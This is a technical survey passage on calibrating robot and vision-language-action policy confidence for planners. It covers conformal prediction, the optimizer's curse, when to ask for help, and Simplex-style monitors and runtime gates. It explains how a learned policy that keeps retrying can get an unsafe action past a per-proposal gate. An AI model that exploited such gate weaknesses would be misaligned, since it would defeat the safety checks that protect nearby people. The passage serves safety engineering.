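The steps of a real task are seldom independent, so calibrating each one separately leaves a wide range for the whole task's chance of success. If each of ten steps fails in 5 of 100 attempts, that chance can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if all the failures fall in the same 5 attempts, perhaps because the bottle was wet, and 0.50 if every failure falls in a different attempt, because 10 × 5 = 50 attempts then fail.

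The range shrinks to a single value if each confidence refers only to attempts in which all earlier steps succeeded. The chance of success is then

P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step 10 | steps 1 to 9),

which is exactly 0.60, with no assumption of independence. An engineer can measure these rates by leaving out attempts that have already gone wrong. The planner's software has to specify which kind of rate it expects, because both look like 0.95.

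To guarantee 95% success on a ten-step task, however failures at different steps depend on one another, each step needs a success rate of 99.5%. Assuming independence would lower this only to 99.49%, so the assumption helps little. Calibrating each step to this level takes more data than calibrating the task as a whole. Under the rank rule for conformal prediction, allowing a 0.5% error rate for each step requires at least 199 calibration attempts, while allowing 5% for the whole task requires at least 19.

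### Picking the best of ten candidates

Now suppose the planner draws ten candidate grasps from the VLA, and all ten have the same true success rate, because success depends mainly on the bottle and on how well the policy has learned the task. This shared rate is normally distributed across situations, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Each candidate's estimate x has an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 0.10.

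Since the estimates are as noisy as the rates are variable, the best guess from a single estimate is halfway between that estimate and the mean:

m = 0.70 + 0.5 × (x − 0.70).

This correction is called shrinkage, and it makes each m calibrated. Of all candidates with m = 0.78, 78% succeed.

The planner, however, takes the highest of the ten. The largest of ten independent errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, and shrinkage has halved the standard deviation to 0.05. The highest m therefore averages

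0.70 + 1.54 × 0.05 ≈ 0.78,

while the true success rate still averages 0.70.

Because the ten candidates are equally good, choosing among them does no harm here. The problem arises when the planner compares the winner with something else, such as a rule to proceed only above 0.75. If all ten share a rate of 0.70, a single candidate passes that rule 16% of the time, but the highest of ten passes it 82% of the time.

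Smith and Winkler (2006) described and named this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth 0 and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. According to Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), it is 0.54 if the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 if they are 3 apart. They had first published 0.22 for values 1 apart.

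The same overestimation happens when a planner looks several decisions ahead. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, describes an analyst who values a decision tree by picking the best-looking option at each branch and then averaging the estimates. Each choice may be sensible, but the estimated value of the whole tree is too high.

### Why calibration of each candidate is not enough

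Smith and Winkler propose combining the estimates with prior knowledge using Bayes' rule before choosing. The example above already does this for each candidate separately, and it still fails. It fails because separate Bayesian estimates leave out the information that the options share, as a reader points out in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

If θᵢ is the true success rate of candidate i, separate calibration means that E[θᵢ | mᵢ] = mᵢ. A planner that compares ten candidates needs the stronger condition

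E[θᵢ | m₁, …, m₁₀] = mᵢ.

If this holds, the winner's estimate is right on average, whichever rule picks the winner. It fails in the example because the other nine estimates also carry information about the shared rate. If one grasp has an estimate of 0.78 and the other nine average 0.70, the high value is probably an error. The correct estimate for all ten uses their average x̄:

0.70 + (10/11) × (x̄ − 0.70).

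The result averages 0.70, as it should.

The overstatement disappears if the candidates' true rates and errors are all independent. The other nine estimates then give no information about the winner, so its own m is the best estimate. With the same standard deviations as before, the highest m and the chosen candidate's true success rate both average 0.81, which means the search has found a better grasp.

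When one policy generates all ten candidates for one bottle, the errors in their estimates are probably closer to shared than independent. An error that shifts all ten estimates by the same amount doesn't change how the candidates compare.

The overstatement grows if the search moves outside the calibration data, because errors there may be larger than the correction assumes. The table shows the average of the highest estimate when the true rate is shared and averages 0.70. The correction is the same throughout.

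| Number of candidates | Errors as expected (0.10) | Errors twice as large (0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

A longer search raises the planner's estimated success rate without improving the robot's performance. When the candidates are independent, larger errors also make the planner overstate success again. With ten candidates, the chosen one's estimated success rate averages 0.87, while its true success rate averages 0.77.

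A planner can choose a worse action when some estimates have larger errors than others. Suppose one familiar grasp has a known success rate of 0.75, and nine unfamiliar grasps have true rates of 0.70 and uncorrected estimates with errors of 0.10. The planner will choose an unfamiliar grasp 96% of the time, and each time its chance of success will be 5 percentage points lower. World models that drift back to familiar, successful states can produce such errors.

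Combining two calibrated forecasts raises a similar problem. Suppose a probe on the VLA and a world model both put the chance of success at 0.8. If they use the same evidence, the combined chance is 0.8. If half of all attempts succeed and the two use independent evidence, it is 0.94. It can also be lower than 0.8. Suppose that in half of the cases where each forecast is 0.8, the other is not, and all of those attempts succeed. Then only 60% of attempts succeed when both are 0.8. As *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out, calibration alone does not determine which case applies.

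### When the plan changes the situation

In the earlier conformal example, the bottle ended up within 31 millimetres of its predicted position in 90% of attempts. Suppose the arm moved slowly in 90% of the calibration attempts and fast in the other 10%, and that the circle contained the bottle in 94% of the slow attempts and 54% of the fast ones. Overall coverage is

0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90.

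The planner now uses the circle to check its plans, finds that fast motions pass the check too, and chooses them 80% of the time because they save time. Coverage falls to

0.2 × 0.94 + 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.62.

Neither the bottle nor the world model has changed. The planner's own choices have broken exchangeability.

Weighting the calibration attempts can restore the guarantee if the engineer can compute the ratio of how often each kind of motion occurs now to how often it occurred during calibration. Here each fast attempt would count 8 times and each slow one about 0.22 times. But a chunk of robot commands can contain 350 numbers, which makes the ratio hard to compute. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) names this as a main obstacle to using such methods in practice.

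A simpler remedy is to calibrate the planner and the model together. The engineer runs the complete system, including the search over candidates, and records each selected plan's confidence and outcome. A correction fitted to these pairs would lower the average confidence in the ten-grasp example from 0.78 to 0.70. The correction holds for new attempts by the same system, but changing from 10 to 100 candidates would require new data.

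The correction itself can also change the planner's behaviour. If a new safety radius makes a robot car drive closer to pedestrians, they may walk differently, and the radius is then out of date. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this by updating the plan in small stages:

1. Start with a radius around each predicted path that is large enough to be safe.
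2. Run the resulting plan many times and find the conformal radius q, which contains the actual paths at the chosen rate.
3. Before changing the plan, add a margin for how much the change could alter other people's movements: r_new ≥ q + β × (change in plan).
4. Run the new plan and repeat.

The constant β limits how strongly people can react to a given change in the robot's commands. If the plan itself also changes smoothly with the radius, the rule has a simple form. For a radius r that is shrinking, the new one is

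r_new = (q + κr)/(1 + κ),

where κ is β times the sensitivity of the plan to the radius. In a simulation with quadcopters, r started at 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres. After five updates it was close to 1 metre.

The other simulation has a car and a pedestrian, and its predictor was deliberately designed to ignore the pedestrian's reaction to the car. The target coverage was 90%, meaning that 90% of the pedestrian's paths should stay within the radius. When the first calibrated radius was kept throughout, coverage fell to near zero. Recalibrating after every change without the extra margin also gave coverage near zero in the early stages, though it recovered later. Recalibrating with the margin kept coverage at the target.

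These failures don't mean that the car hit anyone, because the simulated pedestrian can leave the predicted region by moving away from the car. In the quadcopter test, none of the methods had a similar collapse, and no collisions occurred. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions together and hardly reacted to the changes.

The guarantee holds at each stage with a chosen probability, but only if the starting radius is safe and β limits people's reactions, which is hard to establish for actual pedestrians. The proof that the radius converges also requires κ to be below 1/3, so it doesn't cover the quadcopter test. Each stage took 1,000 runs with the car and 200 with the quadcopters, which would be a lot on real hardware.

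### KnowNo: a set of options instead of one number

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a system that gives the robot a set of possible next steps and calls a person if more than one remains. They describe it as the first use of conformal prediction for planning with language models. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives the instruction and a written description of the scene, and proposes four next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
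2. The language model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters become the scores.
3. Conformal prediction sets a threshold, and the system keeps every option that reaches it.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

The letters make it possible to compare the scores of short and long plans. The probabilities of whole sentences don't allow this because they depend heavily on sentence length.

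Suppose someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. If the plastic bowl scores 0.48, the metal bowl scores 0.37, and the threshold is 0.20, both options remain and the robot asks which one to use. A planner that received only the top option and its confidence of 0.48 would have no indication that the alternative could start a fire.

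To set the threshold, the team collected 400 scenarios with the right option marked. They wanted to be 99% certain that this particular calibration set would give the promised 85% coverage. With 400 scenarios, that requires setting the threshold for about 89% coverage.

For a plan with several steps, KnowNo calibrates whole sequences, much as the alarm band is calibrated on whole rollouts. The score of a sequence is the lowest score that any of its correct steps receives:

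f(sequence) = min_t f(correct step at time t).

The system computes one threshold from these minimum scores and applies it at every step, so a 5% error budget covers the whole plan.

Calibrating on sequences also accounts for how the robot's choices affect the situations it faces later. In the calibration sequences, every earlier step was correct. During use, as long as the right option is in the set, the robot takes it, either alone or with help, and reaches the next situation just as it did in calibration. If the right option is ever missing, the attempt counts as a failure, which the error budget already includes.

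The team tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen and on an arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a limit. The team chose this limit so that both methods would have the same planning success in simulation.

| Test and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Help requested |
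|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of attempts |
| Sorting, Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of attempts |
| Sorting, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for choosing the right plan and asked for less help than Simple Set. The help rates are high partly because the team designed many of the tasks to be ambiguous. In a separate simulated test, with 200 attempts for each of three kinds of ambiguity, KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target.

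With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model biased towards options D and E, 87% of the plans were still right, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. This is how conformal prediction should behave, since it maintains coverage when scores are poor by producing larger sets, which lead to more questions.

The kitchen results also show the main limit of the guarantee, which holds only if the robot can carry out any plan it selects. Because it sometimes could not, only 76% of the tasks succeeded, well short of 85%. The robot completed about 87% as many tasks as it planned correctly. At that rate, it would need the right plan 97% of the time to complete 85% of tasks.

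A failed movement can also undermine the guarantee for later steps. If the arm drops an item, the robot may end up in a situation that never occurs in calibration sequences made up of correct steps. Uncertainty-aware policy steering, a later approach, partly addresses this problem by calibrating the choice of behaviour together with the policy that carries it out.

KnowNo also assumes that the written description of the scene is correct and that people always answer correctly. If the person in the kitchen chose wrongly 5% of the times the robot asked, planning success could fall by about 3 percentage points to 84%, just below the target.

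### Calibrating for the planner's decisions

Some calibration errors don't change what a planner does. Suppose a robot must choose between a fast and a slow motion, and a vision model estimates the probability p that a wine bottle is open. Moving fast with an open bottle spills wine, which has a penalty of 10. Moving slowly always has a penalty of 2 for lost time. The planner should move fast if 10p is less than 2, which means p is below 0.20.

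Suppose the model outputs 0.05 for half of the bottles and 0.15 for the other half, but 15% of the first group and 5% of the second are open. Neither number is calibrated, yet the planner correctly moves fast for both groups and predicts the right average cost, 1.

If a slow motion costs only 1, the threshold drops to 0.10, and the same error makes the planner choose the wrong speed for both groups. Its predicted average cost is 0.75, but the actual average is 1.25.

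Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turn this idea into a definition. A forecast p̂ is *decision calibrated* for a set of cost functions if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

for every cost function ℓ in the set and every decision rule δ that minimises the expected cost under one of them. Here X is the input, Y is the real outcome, and Ŷ is an outcome drawn at random from the forecast.

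With decision calibration, a planner whose cost function is in the set can compute its average cost correctly in advance, and it cannot do better by switching to a decision rule meant for one of the other cost functions. Both guarantees hold on average over all cases, so the planner can still make a poor decision about a particular bottle.

Full calibration requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, but decision calibration needs only polynomially many if the planner chooses from a limited number of actions. For a yes-or-no event, however, decision calibration for all possible choices between two actions is equivalent to full calibration, so it saves data only if there are more outcomes or the set of loss functions is narrower.

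Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm that searches for the way of assigning forecasts to decisions that produces the largest gaps between average forecast and average outcome. It shifts the forecasts in each resulting group to close the gap, then repeats. They tested it on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories and on ImageNet, a general image collection with up to 1,000 categories. It brought expected losses closer to actual losses, but the decisions improved only slightly on the skin images.

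None of these tests involved a robot, and whether a robot's grasp succeeds depends on which grasp the planner chooses. By contrast, a doctor's choice of treatment doesn't change whether a lesion is malignant, and a robot's speed doesn't change whether a bottle is open. The definition therefore suits forecasts about the scene better than forecasts about the robot's own success, which need to be calibrated on attempts using the actions in question.

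Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues found in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* that probabilities can match observed frequencies on average and still give the wrong expected loss for a decision.

A planner can allow for a guarantee that is weaker than decision calibration. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, consider every relationship between forecasts and outcomes that the guarantee permits, and choose the decisions with the best expected result in the worst of these cases. This means planning for the worst outcome when there is no guarantee, and acting as if the forecast were correct when there is decision calibration.

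In tests with a small neural network on two datasets, the cautious rule did better than trusting the forecast when the data changed in ways that preserved the calibration guarantee, and only slightly worse when the data did not change. A planner needs separate information about which guarantee applies, because the guarantee can't be inferred from the forecasts.

### Adjusting the decision directly

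Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, leave the forecast alone and adjust how boldly the robot acts. A single number λ controls boldness, for instance the speed of a conveyor belt from which a robot picks items. After each decision, the controller updates it:

λ_new = λ + η(ε − loss),

where ε is the average loss that the user accepts and η sets the size of the adjustment.

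Suppose the loss is 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one, ε is 0.05, and η is 0.02. Each success raises the speed by 0.001, and each failure lowers it by 0.019. One failure therefore cancels 19 successes, and the speed settles where about 5% of grasps fail.

The average loss after t decisions is at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

Here λ₁ is the starting value. The guarantee requires a setting λ_safe that keeps the average loss over K decisions within ε, whatever happens. The guarantee holds even when the planner affects later situations, because it does not require exchangeable data or an accurate model.

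For a belt that starts at a speed of 0.5 and causes no failures at a standstill, λ_safe is 0 and K is 1. The limit is then 0.05 + 26/t, or about 31% after 100 grasps and 7.6% after 1,000. That may be acceptable for dropped screws, but for wine bottles it allows many breakages before the long-run average becomes useful. Some tasks also have no safe setting, for example when the robot is already holding a bottle that is slipping.

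The main robot experiment used a recorded video of a busy crossing. The simulated robot had to reach a goal while keeping about 2 metres away from people, and λ set how strongly the planner avoided them. (A higher λ meant more caution here, so the update had the opposite sign.)

| Planner | Time to goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 8.6 s | Yes |
| Conformal prediction sets around people, three settings | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes, in all three |
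| Conformal controller, smallest η | 20.0 s | Yes |
| Conformal controller, three larger values of η | 16.2–17.4 s | No |
| Constant strong avoidance | Never reached it | No |

The prediction-set method widened its sets after a wrong prediction about anyone in the scene, including people far from the robot, and often left the robot no path. The conformal controller reacted only to the robot's distance from the nearest person. Even in collision-free runs, the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone, because the controller's guarantee limits an average, not the worst moment.

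These results all come from one scene with a single start and goal. The people in the recording could not see the robot, and some walked into it when it stood still, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real pedestrians and the planner would affect each other.

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that sets λ before deployment. It needs n calibration cases that are exchangeable with the new one, and a loss that never falls as the robot gets bolder. For a target failure rate of 5%, the engineer chooses the boldest setting that fails in at most 0.05(n + 1) − 1 calibration cases, which is 4 when n = 99 and 0 when n = 19. This requires knowing how each case would have turned out at other settings, which usually takes a simulator or many repeated trials.

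### What a message to the planner should contain

A bare 0.82 does not let a planner determine whether it can multiply, compare or threshold the value. The message needs at least four further fields:

| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The bottle stands on the rack, and no contact force has exceeded 200 newtons | Using confidence in a motor command as the chance of safe success |
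| Horizon | From now until five seconds after release, provided the grasp has succeeded | Multiplying rates that already cover the whole task |
| Conditions of validity | This policy and planner version, the best of ten candidates, opaque bottles, speeds up to 0.2 metres per second | Using the value after a wider search or a change of speed |
| Age | Based on an image taken 80 milliseconds ago | Acting on a scene that has since changed |

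If the message contains a set, it should also give the intended coverage and specify whether that coverage applies to one step or a whole sequence. The conditions should identify the calibration data, so that an engineer can check how many attempts support the value and which kinds of objects they included.

The policy version belongs in the message even if an update seems minor. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to robot controllers, treats a threshold as valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data. Using that threshold with the next policy requires an explicit allowance for the change in policy.

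A confidence estimate can become outdated within a single chunk of commands. Suppose the VLA takes 78 milliseconds to compute a chunk, and the robot then executes eight commands of 50 milliseconds each. By the end of the last command, the image used to estimate confidence is 478 milliseconds old. At 0.2 metres per second, the gripper can have moved almost 10 centimetres in that time, enough to reach a bottle that was well clear of it in the image.

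The software should check these fields before the planner uses the value. If a condition no longer holds, it should mark the confidence as invalid instead of subtracting a fixed amount, since nobody has measured how large that amount should be.

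## Deciding when to continue, restrict or stop

Even when a failure probability is valid, what the robot should do next also depends on how bad the failure would be, what the alternatives would prevent, and what drawbacks they have.

### When a call for help is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the attempt fails if the robot carries on. A failure costs F. A call to the operator costs h, mostly in lost time and attention, and the operator prevents a fraction r of the failures that would otherwise happen. The expected cost of continuing is

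pF,

and the expected cost of calling is

h + (1 − r)pF.

Calling is therefore cheaper when

p > h/(rF).

If a broken bottle costs 100, calling the operator costs 5 and the operator prevents 90% of failures, a call is worthwhile when the probability of failure exceeds 5/(0.9 × 100), or about 5.6%.

Suppose the robot reports a risk of 3% when the true risk is 8%. It calculates an expected loss of 3 for continuing and 5.3 for calling, so it continues. The true expected losses are 8 for continuing and 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.8 for calling, so the miscalibration adds 2.2 to the expected loss each time this happens.

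As in the choice between a fast and a slow motion, an error in the predicted failure probability matters only if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of the threshold. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold of 5.6%, and checking it there takes a lot of data. In 50 attempts, a failure rate of 3% produces 1.5 failures on average and a rate of 8% produces 4, a difference that chance can easily hide.

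The threshold depends just as much on the helper. An operator who prevents only half of the failures raises it to 10%, and the robot should then continue at 8%. Operators can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. If they do so in a fraction q of them, the condition becomes

p > (h + qF)/((r + q)F).

With q = 0.02, the original threshold of 5.6% rises to 7.6%.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a robot to predict when help will be useful. Their data come from simulated tunnel exploration, in which operators place waypoints for a robot that has got stuck. The network learns to predict how well the robot will progress alone and after an intervention, and this training also shapes its decision to ask for help. In simulation and a user study, the learned rule made exploration more efficient and reduced unnecessary alerts. Its measure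 of helpfulness isn't quite r, though, because a robot that progresses after an intervention may have made the same progress without it.

The same reasoning applies after a failure, when the robot must choose a repair. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulates failures with known causes, each with its own repair. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one 11 in total, and a question 3. A scripted helper names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. With these numbers, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for a question is 6, the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

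Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models, and none adjusted its questions to the cost in this way. One asked on every attempt at every cost. Another stated a confidence of 100 for every grasp failure, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on a model's measured accuracy and the stated costs, not on its confidence. Their rule therefore works even for a model whose confidence is useless. For example, a model that diagnoses 32% of grasp failures correctly should always ask as long as a question costs less than about 5.3. There were only 35 or 36 test episodes per failure type, however, and larger models may do better.

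The robot must also be able to use the answer it gets when it asks for help. One model chose the right repair 79% of the time when the helper named the cause using the wording in the model's answer list, but only 54% of the time when the helper described the same cause as a person might ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"). An engineer should therefore measure r with the actual people and software.

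Just giving a model the option to call sometimes helps. In the electrical tasks of *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), the option lowered the average cost of an episode, including penalties, by 13.5% to 27.5%. But in one comparison, GPT-4o mini's cost fell from 10,100 to 5,800, while GPT-4o's rose from 10,200 to 10,750.

### Responses between continuing and stopping

The same formula covers slowing down and giving up. A response that costs c and prevents a fraction r of failures has an expected cost of c + (1 − r)pF. The table uses invented values for the bottle example and keeps F at 100.

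| Response | Cost | Failures prevented | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0% | Below 2% |
| Slow down | 1 | 50% | 2% to 10% |
| Call the operator | 5 | 90% | 10% to 44% |
| Put the bottle back and give up | 9 | 99% | Above 44% |

The option to slow down raises the threshold for calling the operator from 5.6% to 10%, so the operator gets fewer calls. It also makes some miscalibration harmless. A robot that reports 3% when the true probability is 8% now slows down, which is the right choice at either value and has an expected cost of 5.

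The share of failures that a response prevents depends on what causes them. Slowing down may prevent many collisions with a moving hand, but it is useless if the gripper is holding the wrong bottle. A monitor that outputs only a failure probability, such as 8%, omits the likely cause, which the robot needs to choose a response.

| Response | Uncertainty it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Little, or about a choice that doesn't affect the outcome | Whether an empty gripper opens now or a second later |
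| Gather another view | Something hidden that a sensor could reveal | Whether the slot in the rack is free |
| Slow down | Events the robot may detect late | A hand that may reach across the table |
| Limit force or workspace | Contact properties, or a position that may be slightly off | How tightly the bottle fits the rack |
| Retreat | Danger ahead, with a way back that is known to be clear | A bottle that has caught on the rack |
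| Stop | No motion is known to be safe, but standing still is | An unidentified object in the arm's path |

Another view is worth its cost only if it can change the decision. Suppose a second camera angle costs 1 and divides the attempts with an 8% failure chance into two groups: nine in ten have a 2% chance and one in ten has a 62% chance. The robot continues in the first group and puts the bottle back in the second. Its expected cost is

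1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9.62 ≈ 3.8,

compared with 5 for slowing down without looking. If the view left every attempt at 8%, the robot would have paid 1 for nothing.

The choice of sensor can determine which of these happens. In Pathak and Krishna's grasp failures, the best image classifier identified the cause 55% of the time, while a classifier using the robot's force and gripper measurements was right 99% of the time. Some of this gap was unavoidable because the causes were grip force, weight and friction, which the simulator doesn't show in its images. The result still supports reading the wrist sensor before interrupting a person. None of the six vision-language models did better from images than always guessing the same cause, but four did when they received the force data as ten lines of text.

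For slowing down, the amount can come from a physical calculation. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, considers a warehouse robot that travels at speed v, takes a time τ to react and brakes at a rate a. With a safety margin m, it needs a clear distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m.

A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres that the robot can rely on, this speed is too high, however confident the policy is. The robot can slow to 1.0 metre per second instead of stopping, because the required distance is then 0.76 metres.

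### When stopping is the wrong response

Stopping a robot can leave a hazard in place. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A rule against hot objects near children would stop the arm with the pan in the air, where the child could still walk into it. They would instead have the robot keep 1.0 metre from the child rather than the usual 0.3, slow down, and put the pan somewhere farther away.

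Stopping can also be dangerous or disruptive, depending on the surroundings. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a driver who was stuck for 50 minutes behind two driverless taxis at an intersection and called the police.

How a robot stops also matters, because cutting the power makes a two-legged robot fall over. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes adding a separate safety controller to the company's humanoid, along with a stop that brings the robot to rest before the power goes off. The robot stops the same way if it loses communication.

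When a planner compares actions, it should assign stopping its own failure probability and loss. If a bottle is slipping out of the gripper, for example, lowering it to the table may have a much lower expected loss than holding still.

### A trusted controller that can take over

A robot needs a fallback when its learned policy is wrong, so that policy can't be the fallback. The *Simplex* architecture, as described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), combines a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is active. The architecture was originally intended for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. *GURU* (2026) traces it to work by Sha in 2001 and notes its later use in flight control and spacecraft.

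The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent harm. It works as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where the action could take the robot before the next check, including delays.
3. If the safe controller could still recover from every such state, the action goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the safe controller takes over now.

In the warehouse example, the safe controller is the brake. At 1.2 metres per second, it can prevent a collision from any distance above 0.95 metres, so the learned policy may drive freely until the robot gets that close. If the brake were half as strong, the limit would be 1.4 metres. A better fallback therefore lets the learned policy stay in control in more situations.

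In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several safe controllers and choose between them as conditions change. A safe controller doesn't need to be able to do the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes capability, which the learned controller has, from authority over the machine, which depends on the monitor.

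The pattern is harder to apply to a robot arm. Braking reliably brings a cart on a level floor to a safe state, but an arm that stops while a bottle is slipping from its grip will still drop it. The engineer has to identify the grasps and positions from which the arm can safely put the bottle down, and the policy has to keep the arm within that set.

A traditional Simplex monitor checks distance and speed and ignores the policy's confidence. If the distance is uncertain, the action has to be safe for every distance in the plausible range. A conformal set can supply that range, such as the circle of 31 millimetres around the bottle's predicted position. The circle misses the bottle in 10% of cases, and in those cases the monitor can approve an unsafe action.

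### Gates that stay valid when the policy retries

A monitor that judges one proposal at a time can fail if the policy keeps proposing. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a gate that wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time. If every candidate is unsafe, the errors are independent and the policy tries again after each rejection, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is

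1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

after ten attempts and 0.92 after fifty. The policy doesn't have to look for weaknesses in the gate, because repetition is enough. As with the ten-step task, the exact figure depends on how far the errors coincide.

Their remedy is to have the gate compute the whole set of permitted actions before it receives a proposal, and to control the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. The policy can then search the set for any length of time, and engineers can replace the policy without repeating the safety argument, provided that no command reaches the motors by another route. The risks of successive decisions still add up, like those of the steps in a plan, and the fallback adds further risk.

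A gate also cannot detect spilled oil that no sensor picks up. If it permits a fast push on 90% of dry tables, it will also permit it on 90% of oily ones that look the same. Wan and colleagues prove more generally that a gate can do better only to the extent that its observations differ between the two cases.

### Three proposals for learned policies

The checks so far cover physical quantities, but a VLA can also make semantic errors, such as putting a hot pan on a wooden table. Kim and colleagues therefore propose two gates. A *decision gate* examines the plan and can reject it, request a new one or prompt the user. An *action gate* runs at the motor control rate and adjusts commands that would violate a physical limit. A separate monitoring layer supplies both gates with risk estimates.

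The gates need to be coordinated, because safety margins add up. If three components each widen the forbidden zone by 5 centimetres on both sides of a 40-centimetre gap, only 10 centimetres remain, and a gripper 12 centimetres wide can't pass. Any one of these margins alone would leave 30 centimetres. Kim and colleagues suggest that the decision gate should reject a plan only if the action gate can't maintain the necessary distance.

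*Silent Failures in Physical AI* proposes a *runtime authorization boundary* that checks a command before it becomes motion. The boundary receives the proposed action, the estimated state, the active limits and evidence such as sensor health. It can authorize, modify or block the action, use the fallback or escalate. It authorizes the action only if every required check succeeds, and it keeps a record for later investigation. One check is whether the state estimate is good enough to act on. This catches a harmless instruction that leads to a feasible command based on an outdated map, which a language filter and a motor controller would both let through. The paper's author is the founder and chief executive of the company STATE16.

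In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando argues that a policy should output a structured proposal that includes preconditions, the policy's confidence in the state, an expiry time and a fallback, which may be to stop, retreat, ask, or hand over to a remote operator. Software on a nearby computer can approve or change the proposal, but the controller on the robot always keeps the final power to stop.

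These designs fit together, with Ando's proposal as the input to an authorization check that both gates carry out. All three lack evidence and are justified only by examples and earlier work. The weakest point is the decision gate's independence from the policy. If the gate is a vision-language model trained on much the same data as the policy, both may misread the same scene, a limitation Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their own design.

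### A safety distance that grows with the age of a verdict

A vision-language model may take half a second to judge whether the object near the arm is a box or a hand. The scene can change in that time, so the judgment needs an expiry time. Ando gives 500 milliseconds as an example for a proposed action. A fixed expiry time is simple, but it means the robot relies fully on the judgment at 499 milliseconds and disregards it at 501.

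A gradual version lets the robot's belief that the object is a person return to a cautious starting value:

b(A) = b₀ + (b_new − b₀)e^(−A/T).

A is the age of the verdict, b_new is the belief just after it, b₀ is the cautious value, and T sets how quickly the verdict loses its influence. The arm's safety distance grows linearly with b. Suppose it is 3 centimetres when b is 0 (certainly an object) and 13 when b is 1 (certainly a person). If b₀ is 0.6, T is one second, and a verdict of "box" lowers the belief to 0.1, the distance is 4.0 centimetres just after the verdict, 7.2 after one second and 8.8 after three.

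The software has to measure the age from the moment the camera took the image. If the model takes 0.4 seconds to produce an answer and the software starts counting only when the answer arrives, the distance begins at 4.0 centimetres instead of 5.6.

The formula can also reduce the distance without any evidence that a person has left. After a verdict of "person" raises the belief to 0.9, the distance shrinks from 12 centimetres towards 9 as the verdict ages. It is safer to let age only increase the distance, and to wait for new evidence before reducing it.

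Even with a correct clock, a slow model can't react in time to a fast-moving hand. At one metre per second, a hand travels 40 centimetres while the model processes the image, far more than the distances above. A fast sensor that responds to anything nearby has to handle that case, and the slower model can set the clearance around stationary objects.

### Whether confidence may lift a limit

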